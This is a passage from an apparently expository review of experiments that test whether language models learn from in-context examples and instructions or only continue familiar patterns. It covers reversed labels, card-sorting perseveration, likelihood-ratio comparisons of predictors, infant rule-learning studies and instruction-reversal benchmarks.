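Experimenters can also create a conflict by changing the labels in the examples. Suppose a context contains film reviews, half labelled "positive" and half "negative". The experimenter can assign the labels at random or reverse them, so that "I loved every minute" is labelled "negative". The table shows how three idealised models would score if the experimenter still counted the usual labels as correct.

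| Labels in the examples | Recognises the familiar task | Learns which label goes with which review | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | 100% | 0% | 50% |

If the examples reverse the usual labels but answers are still scored against the usual ones, a score of 0% would be strong evidence of learning, because the model's training favours the usual labels and only the examples supply the reversed ones. A score near 100% suggests that the model only recognised the task.

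Scores in between can be ambiguous. If a model relies on recognition for a share r of the reviews and learns from the examples for the rest, its expected scores are

random labels: r + (1 − r) / 2

reversed labels: r

When r is one half, the model scores 50% on reversed labels, the same as a guesser. On random labels it scores 75% while the guesser still scores 50%, so testing with both kinds of label distinguishes the model from the guesser.

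As Niu and colleagues recount, Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that models often classified correctly even after the researchers shuffled the labels. This seemed to suggest that the pairing of examples and labels hardly mattered. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found that smaller models relied heavily on the usual meanings of labels, while large ones could learn from labels with unrelated meanings. The experiments by Pan and colleagues help reconcile these findings, because a model can ignore shuffled labels on a familiar task and still learn new ones when a task requires it.

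However, a model needs to learn fairly little to follow reversed labels. It could recognise the usual task, work out the usual answer and give the opposite, so it need only learn from the examples that the labels are reversed. With more than two labels, an experimenter could rearrange them in a way that isn't a simple reversal, and the model would have to learn more from the examples.

The competing pattern may also come from training rather than the context. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) changed elementary school problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked. Adding examples of other changed problems improved the models' answers, but a gap of more than 30% remained between the original and changed problems.

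### Is in-context learning learning?

Two studies from 2025 asked more broadly what models gain from examples. Besides the copying tests described earlier, Niu and colleagues had models repeat the word at a given position in a list of random words. The model has to infer the position from examples such as "Tim crane yes -> crane", where the answer is the second word.

With lists of four words, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was right 78% of the time for the first position and 90% for the last, but only 22% and 30% for the two in the middle, where choosing at random would give 25%. An exact procedure for selecting a position should work equally well anywhere in the list. Even the 90% may overstate what the model inferred, since it could get the last position right by repeating the most recent word.

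In another test, Pythia had to label a sequence according to which of two marker words it contained. It scored 99% when the sequence had no extra words and 67% when it had ten. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but does not amount to a symbolic algorithm, because performance depends on how common the tokens are and how the task is set up.

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, started from a definition in learning theory. Suppose a learner sees examples drawn from a distribution P and then faces new cases drawn from a distribution Q. It has learned the task if its error is very likely to stay below a fixed limit for any Q, including distributions that differ from P. This requirement works like a probe item, because a learner that relies on an incidental regularity in the examples should fail when the regularity disappears.

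The experiment tested four models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5, on nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions for each. The tasks included checking whether a string contained an even number of zeros and whether one string was the reverse of another. Prompts contained up to 100 examples. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so 95% was the best score a model could expect by learning the rule.

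Averaged over the models, the best accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed sequence in a string, 80% for counting zeros, 61% for reversed strings and 16% for adding up a vending machine's balance. Models usually did best with 50 to 100 examples. Accuracy declined as the test items became less like the examples, more than three times as steeply when the prompt included worked reasoning steps as with examples alone. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it.

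Some of the comparisons exaggerate the weakness. On counting zeros, a small neural network scored 95%, but it trained on 2,000 strings, while the language models saw at most 100. De Wynter also marked answers in the wrong format as errors, which helps explain why accuracy with two examples and no instructions averaged about 20% on several yes-or-no tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

One of de Wynter's controls resembles the A-not-B test. When every example had the label "no", GPT-4o's average accuracy matched or exceeded its usual level. It may still have repeated the label rather than resisted the pattern, because its usual averages ranged from only 43% to 58% across the main types of prompt, and answering "no" every time would score about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test. Separate scores for the "yes" and "no" items would show which it did.

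The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they use different standards. Niu and colleagues asked whether models can succeed on material they have not memorised, while de Wynter asked whether they still succeed when the material changes. Both found that performance depends on features that an exact rule would ignore. Neither tested models trained to reason at length before answering, which de Wynter expects to do better but remain brittle.

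### Rules that change without notice

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match is right. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without notice. Continuing to sort by the old rule is called perseveration.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave a text version to six models that answered without written reasoning. The instructions said that the rule would change but not when. The models sorted 27% to 44% of the cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier studies. A sorter that kept each rule until it failed and then tried the others would make at most two mistakes under each of the six rules, or 12 in the 102 cards, provided that no option matched a card on two features. It would score at least 88%.

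Between 31% and 50% of the models' answers followed the previous rule, but this may not be perseveration, because the models may never have learned that rule. Across the models, accuracy didn't improve as a rule stayed in force. Gemma2-9B gave the correct answer 27% of the time, followed the previous rule 36% of the time and made other errors 36% of the time, which is about what choosing among three rules at random would produce.

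More recent models do much better. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and let them reason before each answer. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row. A model scored 5/g for a rule it completed in g cards, and zero for a rule it didn't complete. Eleven people averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could see their earlier answers, as the models could. Many models reached the human range, and the best matched or exceeded it when the cards were presented as text. Models generally did worse with pictures of the cards.

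On the version with three rules, a perfect sorter that didn't anticipate the changes would average about 0.79 if every card distinguished the rules, because after each change it would get the first card wrong and then have to guess between the other two rules. A higher score could come from cards that fit more than one rule, or from noticing that the rule always changes after five correct answers. If a model switched rules after the fifth correct answer, before any feedback showed that the old rule was wrong, that would be a sign that it had inferred how the test worked.

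On picture cards, most of the weaker models' errors came after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or returned to one that feedback had already ruled out. Notes summarising the feedback tended to help, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance even in the hardest picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues allowed reasoning, but they also used newer models than de Langis and colleagues and changed the procedure, so the improvement can't be credited to reasoning alone.

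### When continuing the pattern is reasonable

The main weakness of conflict tests is that following the pattern may be the sensible choice. Suppose a solver has seen k answers, all A, and knows nothing about how the questioner arranges the options. If every possible long-run share of A answers was equally likely at the outset, a standard result in probability gives

P(next answer is A) = (k + 1) / (k + 2)

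The pattern alone makes A 80% likely after three examples and 96% likely after 25. If the question alone makes the solver 90% sure of B, the odds from the question are 9 to 1 for B, while the odds from 25 examples are 26 to 1 for A. Combining them leaves only a 26% chance that the answer is B. After 25 examples, the solver should choose B only if the question alone makes it more than 96% sure.

Han and colleagues' main findings fit this calculation as well as a lack of inhibition. The pattern had little effect on science questions, which were easy for the models, and longer patterns usually did more harm. Their example of Gemini failing elementary school questions is harder to defend as sound inference, because a capable model should give the correct answers a probability close to 1.

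An experimenter could tell the model that a coin toss decided the order of the options in every question. The run of A answers would then carry no information about the next answer, and a model that had been using it as evidence should ignore it. A model that was only continuing the pattern would still choose A. The experimenter would also need to check that the model had understood the statement, which is a separate problem when written instructions conflict with examples.

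Reversed labels have the same weakness, since a model may ignore them because it treats them as mistakes. One of Niu and colleagues' tasks avoids this by stating the change outright. The prompt is about what would follow if Canada and Germany switched capitals, so Ottawa is clearly the right answer for Germany.

In card sorting, feedback indicates that the old rule no longer works. The first error after a change is unavoidable unless the model has predicted the change, and a second might be reasonable if the feedback could be faulty. Returning to the old rule after several corrections is much harder to justify. Counting errors by how many corrections came before them would therefore measure perseveration better than an overall score. The same method could be used for an agent that keeps pursuing an old goal after its user has assigned a new one.

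## Comparing answers with explicit copying and inference predictors

Conflict tests often produce scores too low for a perfect rule follower and too high for a pure copier. An experimenter can still learn from such a score by building a predictor for each explanation. A predictor lists how probable each answer to every probe item would be if that explanation were true. The experimenter can then check which predictor comes closer to the model's answers.

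### The likelihood ratio

In the ABA test, the model reads "ga ti ga", "li na li" and "wo fe", and has to add a syllable. One predictor is a rule learner that makes errors 10% of the time, so it gives "wo" a probability of 0.9 and "fe" 0.1. The other is a copier that repeats either syllable at random, which gives each 0.5. If k of n answers follow the rule, the likelihood ratio is

LR = [0.9^k × 0.1^(n − k)] / 0.5^n

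For eight rule-consistent answers in ten, the ratio is 0.00430 / 0.00098, so the answers are about 4.4 times as probable under the rule learner as under the copier. This is weak evidence, since anyone who initially thought the copier five times as likely should still lean slightly towards it. With 80 rule-consistent answers in 100, the success rate is the same, but the ratio is 4.4 to the tenth power, or nearly 3 million.

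The larger figure holds only if the 100 answers are independent. Asking about "wo fe" 100 times would mostly measure whether the model is biased toward "wo" over "fe", so each item needs new syllables.

### Mixtures and further rivals

A ratio of 3 million to 1 shows that the rule learner predicts the answers better than the random copier, but a third predictor may do better than both. Suppose a model follows the rule 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two syllables at random. It will be right 80% of the time, and 80 correct answers in 100 favour this mixture over the rule learner with 10% errors by about 85 to 1.

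The total score cannot separate the mixture from a rule learner that makes errors 20% of the time, because both give every correct answer a probability of 0.8. Breaking the score down by item type may help. Suppose 50 of the 100 items have ABA examples and 50 have ABB examples, and the model gets 30 of the ABA items and all 50 ABB items right, for a total of 80. A model that follows the rule 60% of the time and otherwise repeats the latest syllable would be right on 60% of ABA items and every ABB item. The breakdown favours this predictor over uniform 20% errors by about 13 million to 1.

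But I chose the 60% after seeing the score, and a predictor with adjustable numbers has an unfair advantage over one without them.

 The remedy is to set such numbers using half of the items and score the predictors on the other half.

### Examples that fit two rules

Two explanations can also make different predictions about which rule a learner will take from ambiguous examples. In *Decisions, decisions*, Gerken (2005) tested this on nine-month-olds with strings from the study by Marcus and colleagues. One group heard "leledi", "wiwije", "jijili" and "dedewe", which share only the pattern AAB. Another heard "leledi", "wiwidi", "jijidi" and "dededi", which follow AAB but all end in "di". Half of each group heard ABA versions instead.

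The table shows average listening times in seconds, with 16 infants in each row. The test strings are those that were consistent and inconsistent for infants who had learned from AAB strings.

| Examples | Consistent test strings | Inconsistent test strings | Time, consistent | Time, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied endings | kokoba, popoga | bakoba, gapoga | 13.51 | 10.14 |
| All with "di" | kokoba, popoga | bakoba, gapoga | 10.74 | 10.18 |
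| All with "di" | kokodi, popodi | kodiko, podipo | 9.33 | 6.25 |

After varied examples, infants told the new AAB and ABA strings apart, but after examples with "di", they did so only when the test strings also contained "di". They seem to have learned the narrower of the two rules that fit those examples.

The evidence is thin. The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, and Gerken mentions a pilot study that failed to reproduce the original AAB and ABB result with seven-month-olds. The larger replications that failed later are further reason for caution. But the design is also useful for studying language models, because it makes the choice of rule depend on which examples the learner sees.

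### Why four examples favour the narrower rule

Suppose someone draws each example at random from all the strings a rule allows. With four syllables available for A and four for B, AAB allows 16 strings, while "AA then di" allows only four. The string "leledi" therefore has a probability of 1/16 under the broad rule and 1/4 under the narrow one. For four examples that all end in "di",

LR = (1/4)⁴ / (1/16)⁴ = 4⁴ = 256

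The examples favour the narrow rule by 256 to 1, compared with only 4 to 1 for a single example. If AAB were the rule, it would be a strange coincidence that every string ended in the same syllable. The psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths called this preference for rules that allow fewer possibilities the "size principle".

In 2011 Frank and Tenenbaum built the principle into three ideal observers, programs that calculate what a learner should conclude from given assumptions. *A Hierarchical Probabilistic Language-of-Thought Model of Human Visual Concept Learning* (Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi, 2016) explains how these programs represent a rule. Each position in a rule holds a particular syllable, a copy of the syllable in another position, or any syllable. Every rule starts out equally likely, so only the examples can make one more likely than another. The first program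 has perfect memory, the second has imperfect memory, and the third can learn several rules at once.

The programs prefer "AA then di" only because their list of possible rules includes that combination. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* points out that the rules "starts with a repetition" and "ends in di" are equally broad when taken separately. Gerken's infants could have passed the last test by noticing only where "di" came. Testing them on a string such as "kopodi", which ends in "di" but contains no repetition, would help show whether they had learned the combination.

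The calculation also predicts that one AAB string without "di" should be enough to eliminate the narrow rule, however many strings came before, because such a string has a probability of zero under that rule. *Infants use rational decision criteria for choosing among models of their input* (Gerken, 2010) compares this to a list of numbers. After 80, 10, 200 and 30, "divisible by 10" looks like a better guess than "divisible by 2", but adding a few numbers such as 58 and 142 would reverse that.

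Eighteen infants heard two minutes of strings containing "di", except for three counterexamples among the last five strings. They then distinguished AAB from ABA in new syllables. Another 18 infants heard music followed by the same five strings and showed no significant difference between AAB and ABA, so the last five strings alone were probably not enough. The difference between the first 18 infants and the earlier "di" group was statistically significant, which makes this better evidence than the original comparison.

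### Coincidence or salience

Sensitivity to the coincidence is evidence of inference because all the strings with "di" are consistent with AAB. The absence of strings such as "leleje" counts against AAB, since they would probably have appeared if the broad rule were true. A learner that only continues the arrangement of same and different syllables would treat both sets of examples alike.

But a simpler learner could produce the same result. *Bayesian learning and the psychology of rule induction* (Endress, 2013) proposes that infants detect repetitions, notice what comes at the edges of a string, and expect new strings to match every regularity they have learned. After examples with "di", both "kokoba" and "bakoba" break one of those regularities, so infants have less reason to treat them differently. Infants would not need to estimate how many strings each rule allows.

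Endress also tested the size principle on adults. They heard ABB patterns in human speech, then chose between AAB patterns in speech and ABB patterns made of rhesus monkey calls. Most chose speech, although "any three speech syllables" is a much broader rule than ABB. Frank (2013), in *Throwing out the Bayesian baby with the optimal bathwater*, replies that monkey calls are so striking that the choice is weak evidence about specificity, and that a good theory needs to include both specificity and salience. Frank also objects that Endress's account does not specify in advance which regularities infants will pick up. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* describes the dispute as unsettled.

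Overlan and colleagues found that adults often choose the broader of two rules that fit the examples. Participants saw three objects, each made of three parts in a row. In one group, the first part was always the same and the other two matched each other. The narrow rule fixes the first part and requires a different matching pair after it, while the broader rule, ABB, lets the first part vary. With five kinds of part, the narrow rule allows four objects and ABB allows 20. Three examples should therefore favour the narrow rule by 5³, or 125 to 1, yet many participants accepted objects with a different first part. They may have found the broader rule more plausible from the start.

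The researchers also compared their rule-based model with a similarity model, which is close to literal copying. The similarity model scores a test object by how few changes would turn it into one of the examples. If the example is "aba", the object "abb" needs one change and "cdc" needs three, so the model scores "abb" higher. A learner that has learned the ABA pattern should prefer "cdc". Across 24 test objects, the rule-based model matched people's answers reasonably well and the similarity model did poorly.

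An experimenter could test for inference more directly by giving a language model the same strings with two different accounts of how someone had selected them. If the experimenter had decided beforehand to show only strings ending in "di", the shared ending would be no evidence about the rule, and the ratio would fall from 256 to 1. A learner that merely tallies endings would give the same answers under both accounts. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people generalising properties followed the size principle more often when told that the examples had been drawn from the category in question, though not consistently.

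### Memorising and generalising transformers

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with two explicit predictors throughout training. In the simplest of its three tasks, the training data came from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls. The transformer read a series of draws from one urn and predicted the next ball.

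The memorising predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the training urns. It works out how likely each urn is, given the draws so far, and averages their predictions. The generalising predictor treats every possible mix of colours as equally likely at the outset. For an urn with m colours, after n draws of which n_c had colour c, it gives

P(next ball has colour c) = (n_c + 1) / (n + m)

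With two colours, this is the formula used earlier for a run of A answers. Suppose the training set has two urns, one 90% red and one 10% red, and a new urn yields 60 red balls in 100 draws. The memorising predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the 90% urn, so it gives red a probability of 0.90 on the next draw. The generalising predictor gives 61/102, or about 0.60.

Wurgaft and colleagues placed each network between the two predictors using

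relative distance = ½ × [1 + (distance to generalising − distance to memorising) / distance between the two predictors]

The result is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor. A value of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the network could be averaging the two or doing something far from both, so the researchers also measured its distance from each predictor. They tested other candidates too, such as always predicting the overall average, but these soon matched the network less closely than the generalising and memorising predictors did.

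Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks often generalised first and memorised later. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising predicts the training data better but requires a longer description, because it has to list every task. Early in training the simpler generalising method prevails, and with enough data the more accurate memorising method replaces it.

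They turned this explanation into a third predictor, a weighted average of the first two whose weights depend on the number of tasks and the amount of training. With only three numbers fitted for each setting, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on linear regression and matched 92% of their answers on a classification task. It also predicted that the switch to memorising would take disproportionately longer as the number of tasks grew, which the researchers then observed. That confirmed prediction is much stronger evidence for the explanation than a good fit to known results.

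The comparison covers only sequences like those in training, and richer tasks may need more than two predictors. Neither predictor literally copies. The memorising predictor resembles recognising a known task, and the generalising one resembles learning a new task. On the urns, though, the generalising predictor only needs to count colours, which doesn't require understanding what the balls are or why anyone is drawing them.

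### From random flips to repetition

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and related models shifted sharply from random-looking output to exact repetition as a pattern in the context grew longer. Inference would produce this kind of sharp shift. Suppose a learner starts out thinking a fair coin is 1,000 times as likely as a particular repeating pattern. Each flip that matches the pattern doubles the pattern's odds, because the pattern predicts the flip with certainty and the coin gives it a probability of one half. The pattern's probability is about 3% after five matching flips, 51% after ten and 97% after 15.

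A copying circuit whose confidence grows with each successful match could also change its predictions quickly, so a sharp change alone is not enough to distinguish copying from inference. An experimenter would need to work out each predictor's full curve and compare both with the model's probabilities at every context length.

### Language models and Bayesian rule learners

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) used the same kind of comparison to explain people's answers, with language models and a Bayesian program as the predictors. The task was to work out which objects count as "wudsy" from labelled examples that varied in size, colour and shape. The 112 hidden rules ranged from "blue" to "same shape as a yellow object". The Bayesian program builds rules from logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not", and weighs them against the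 examples. Across four experiments, language models predicted people's answers at least as well as the Bayesian program.

A language model can therefore resemble people without using the same rules as the Bayesian program. Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to state its rule each time it labelled a set of objects. On the 34 rules that needed only simple logical operators, its labels agreed with its stated rule for 96.3% of objects, but its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian program. GPT-4 still labelled 93.4% of objects correctly towards the end of each run, about the same as people.

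One of these rules shows how accuracy can hide the difference. The true rule was "if it is a circle, it is blue", which accepts everything except circles of other colours. GPT-4 stated the rule as "rectangle or triangle", which fits 93% of the labels it had seen. The two rules disagree only about blue circles, so both would get a perfect score on a test without any. The Bayesian program's best guess was "not circle", which is the same mistake. Two predictors can therefore agree on some items even when their overall performance differs greatly.

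### When a good fit leaves the mechanism open

Endress objects that researchers can adjust Bayesian models to fit almost any data, and that a good fit does not show that infants perform the calculations. Frank agrees that a fit would not prove people to be ideal reasoners, but argues that explicit models are still useful because they make assumptions visible and give quantitative predictions. He compares the problem to working out how an alien computer functions, where knowing what it computes only loosely limits how it might work inside.

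With the urns, one machine might weigh every possible mix of colours by the evidence, while another might count the balls drawn of each colour, add one to each count and divide by the new total. Both produce exactly the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many answers an experimenter collects.

Interventions can separate such machines because a hypothesis about how a machine works also predicts what will happen when someone changes a part. In the patching experiments on ABA and ABB, for example, a head might carry a syllable or the syllable's role. Both hypotheses predict "wo" before patching, but only the role hypothesis predicts "fe" afterwards.

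The experimenter can score these predictions in the same way as ordinary answers. Suppose each hypothesis allows for 10% errors and the model answers "fe" in seven of ten patched runs. These results favour the role hypothesis over the syllable hypothesis by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. But the patch may have disrupted the model so that it chose at random, and random choice fits the results about twice as well as the role hypothesis does. If the model answered "fe" in nine of ten runs, the results would favour the role hypothesis over random choice by about 40 to 1.

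Ablation also tests such predictions, since switching off a head that the answers depend on should lower accuracy. An experimenter without access to the model's internals can remove part of the context instead. In the made-up-word test, a copier might answer "wug-or-um" because the closest example is "big one zud = zud-or-um". If the experimenter deletes that example and leaves one for "small many" that ends in "-il-nak", the copier should switch to "wug-il-nak". A model that applies the definitions should answer "wug-or-nak" both times.

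## What shows that an instruction was understood

The simplest way to find out whether a model used an instruction is to delete it and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a prompt begins "Decide whether each film review is positive or negative", then gives four labelled reviews and a fifth without a label. Most models would label the fifth correctly without the instruction, because the labelled reviews show the task and the answer format, and the task is common in training data. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the instruction had any effect, let alone that the model understood it.

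Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in carrying out requests, on multiple-choice exam questions with options numbered 1 to 4. Deleting the instruction to pick the correct option and reply with only its number lowered average accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### Early warnings

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Some prompts asked that question properly ("Are we justified in saying that ...?"). Others asked something else, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark about overcooking bonito flakes. Models trained on a few dozen examples learned about as fast with the irrelevant prompts as with the proper ones.

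Even with no examples, T0++, an instruction-tuned model, scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the first sentence was grammatical, the same as with a proper prompt. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered this question would have scored only 52.7%. The choice of answer words mattered more than the instruction. A misleading prompt answered with "yes" or "no" often worked better than a proper prompt answered with "cat" or "dog".

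The comparison assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that people also fall back on judging whether one sentence follows from the other. When the prompt contained only a complaint about Middle English inflections, people scored 79% and four models scored between 67% and 83%. Success with an irrelevant prompt therefore doesn't count against a model.

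Misleading prompts, which asked something other than whether a sentence followed from a passage, were more informative because the researchers chose sentences for which the two questions had opposite answers. According to one passage, a male rabbit is a buck and a female is a doe. The prompt asked whether "A female rabbit is called a buck" contained many of the same words. It does, but it doesn't follow from the passage. People generally answered the question in the prompt, while T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, tended to answer whether the sentence followed from the passage. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but inconsistently.

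In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) altered the instructions used during training. They reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of allowed answers and removed the definitions of other tasks. The resulting models did almost as well on new tasks as models trained on full definitions. But each prompt also contained two worked examples, which may have made the definition redundant.

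After Kung and Peng trained a model on one item per task, it got 43% of classification answers right, up from about 13%. A program that picked at random from the allowed labels got 42.6%, so most of the improvement could have come from learning which answers were allowed. Alpaca, a model trained on varied user requests, did depend on the task definitions. When Kung and Peng removed them, its score on tasks that required writing text fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

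### Reversing one word

"Answer the multiple-choice question correctly" becomes the opposite request if "correctly" changes to "incorrectly". The question, options and format stay the same, so a model that relies on those will give the same answer both times. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, used this pair and similar ones with five sizes of Qwen3.5. They also asked for the opposite of a text's sentiment and for twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their measure covers only items that the model can solve:

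failure rate = items answered correctly under both instructions / items answered correctly under the ordinary instruction

If a model solves 80 of 100 items normally and still gives the correct answer to 20 of those 80 after the reversal, its failure rate is 25%. The rate counts only items the model normally solves, because otherwise a weak model would appear to follow the instruction just by answering incorrectly. The table gives failure rates in per cent on three of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

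| Parameters | Reading questions (give a wrong option) | Film reviews (give the opposite sentiment) | Arithmetic (give twice the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96 | 94 | 61 |
| 2 billion | 98 | 84 | 22 |
| 4 billion | 81 | 37 | 20 |
| 9 billion | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| 27 billion | 4 | 9 | 18 |

The smallest models could do much of the reading and sentiment tasks but hardly responded to the reversal. The largest usually did what the changed instruction required. The film reviews give the clearest evidence, because a model that avoids one of two labels has to give the other. In arithmetic, any number except the original answer counts as a success, even if a model asked for twice 12 replies 25. The 2-billion-parameter model also solved only about 11 of the 180 original arithmetic problems, so its 22% comes from two or three answers.

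A model might still take the word "incorrectly" as a cue to play a familiar game of giving wrong answers. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against training habits, includes a harder version in which the model must answer a specified number of easy questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, so the cue alone isn't enough to determine how many to get wrong.

### Keeping the meaning and changing the wording

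A model that has understood a request should also respond the same way to a paraphrase. For example, "Classify the sentiment of the following text, then return the opposite sentiment" means the same as an instruction to identify the correct sentiment and output the incorrect label. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had an average failure rate of 57% over three such wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Given that spread, the model must have failed on no more than about 6% of items with one wording and on at least 84% with another. An experimenter who tried only one wording could have concluded either that the model follows reversed instructions or that it ignores them.

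Lim and Lim varied the labels on multiple-choice options. Across 20 models, average accuracy was 63% with the labels 1 to 4, 42% with A to D and 33% with I to IV. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model scored 64% with numbers and 0% with letters. A lack of subject knowledge can't explain that difference. Lim and Lim accepted only replies that exactly matched the label, so the model was probably answering in some other form. That would mean it failed to follow the instruction "Respond with only the letter", but it wouldn't show that it misunderstood which task it was doing. The models were also compressed to save memory, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the choice of labels.

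In another test, the researchers left the options blank, so the models could only guess. With letters as labels, the models averaged 14%, well below the 25% expected from picking a letter at random. Lim and Lim take this to mean that the models can't carry out even a basic instruction. But a model that sensibly pointed out that the options were missing would have scored zero.

### Combining familiar operations

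A familiar request may work because the model has seen many like it, so a third control combines familiar operations in an unusual way. Take the list "red, green, blue, gold" and two instructions:

- Reverse the list, then delete the first item. (Answer: blue, green, red)
- Delete the first item, then reverse the list. (Answer: gold, blue, green)

The two instructions contain nearly the same words, so a model that reacts to "reverse" and "delete" without using their order will give the same answer to both. The experimenter should test each operation alone first. If a model gets each right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get the combination right about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). A score of 50% would suggest that the model has trouble combining them.

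*RELIC*, an evaluation framework, applies this idea on a larger scale. The model receives the rules of an artificial grammar and a string, with no worked examples, and must decide whether the rules can generate the string. Applying a single rule is easy, but the model has to find and combine many of them to reach the answer. Researchers can generate new grammars indefinitely and make them more complex as models improve. Yang and colleagues tested a small version of the same ability with made-up words, although their prompts included examples that a model could copy.

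### Examples that contradict the instruction

The fourth control sets the instruction against a pattern. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026), a user asks a model to answer "USA" to every question, but the conversation then shows the model giving between one and 50 "EU" answers, which the experimenters wrote. They tested 13 models on five instructions like this one, which always required the same word or sentence, and on eight that required varied answers, such as translating each question into Russian after a series of French translations.

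With fixed answers, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49% and Qwen3 235B 1%. Scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions did not predict these rates. Reasoning before answering raised the rate in both models tested with and without it, from 2% to 68% for Hermes-4 70B with fixed answers and from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 with varied answers.

A model that answers "EU" may be copying the earlier replies, or it may have inferred that the user no longer wants "USA". Hermes-4's written reasoning contains signs of both. In one conversation, it concluded that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, since all the earlier replies were in French, and it answered in French. In another, it noticed that the earlier "EU" replies were wrong, resolved to write "USA", and then wrote "EU". The first looks like inference and the second like continuation,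 but a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

Another comparison points towards copying. Camassa and Shiller added a task with one-word answers that depended on the question and another with varied sentences unrelated to the question. Gemma-3 27B and GPT-5.2 resisted the contrary examples much better when the answers varied. If the models were inferring what the user wanted, it is hard to see why a repeated word should influence them more than an equally consistent series of different sentences. But Llama 3.3 did the reverse, following the instruction 93% of the time with one-word answers and only 51% and 73% in the two versions with varied sentences.

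The researchers also told six models that the earlier replies had been fixed in advance, which removes any reason to treat them as evidence of the user's wishes. Gemma-3 12B then followed the instruction 54% of the time instead of 14%, and four others improved less. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute the fall to noise in a small sample, but it seems too large for that. Under the new instruction, the fixed replies would stop "at some point", and the model may have assumed that they hadn't stopped yet.

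A single sentence can have a similar effect. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 pairings of 30 words. For example, if "letter" means "mouse", the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". The instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59%. Adding an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made the usual word more likely than the substitute again. The same sentence had almost no effect without the instruction.

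This may not have been disobedience. Someone who has agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" can still write "mouse" when they mean a mouse. One of the alternative wordings explicitly instructed the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. Goworek and Dubossarsky found the same general pattern with that wording, which suggests that the model had linked the two words without understanding exactly what it was supposed to do.

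### Do instructions and examples produce the same representation?

If an instruction and a set of examples produced the same internal state in a model, researchers could look for that state to check whether the model had understood the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tests this with function vectors, which are the summed outputs of attention heads that carry a task such as "name the capital".

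The original method compares intact examples with shuffled ones. To extend it to instructions, the researchers needed comparison prompts that gave no information about the task. They used passages of ordinary text, strings of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, and instructions for other tasks. They then scored the attention heads as in the original method, using the heads' outputs on prompts such as "Map a country to its capital city", and built the vector from the 20 highest-scoring heads.

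Without any instruction or examples, the best models got fewer than 20% of the answers right, and adding the vector raised this to over 50%. But the heads were mostly different from those that carried the task when the model learned it from examples. Of the top 20 heads, the two methods shared seven in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Even four is more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

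Heads identified from instructions were also fairly useful for building a vector from examples, while heads identified from examples were less useful for instructions. Instruction vectors generally worked better in models that had been trained to follow instructions, but that training did not increase the number of shared heads. The training may have added a second way to identify a task instead of connecting instructions to the existing one. Davidson and colleagues studied simple tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters and note that a common representation could exist in a form their method can't detect. Still, success with examples is poor evidence that a model would manage the same task from an instruction alone.

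### Why the test needs a baseline without examples

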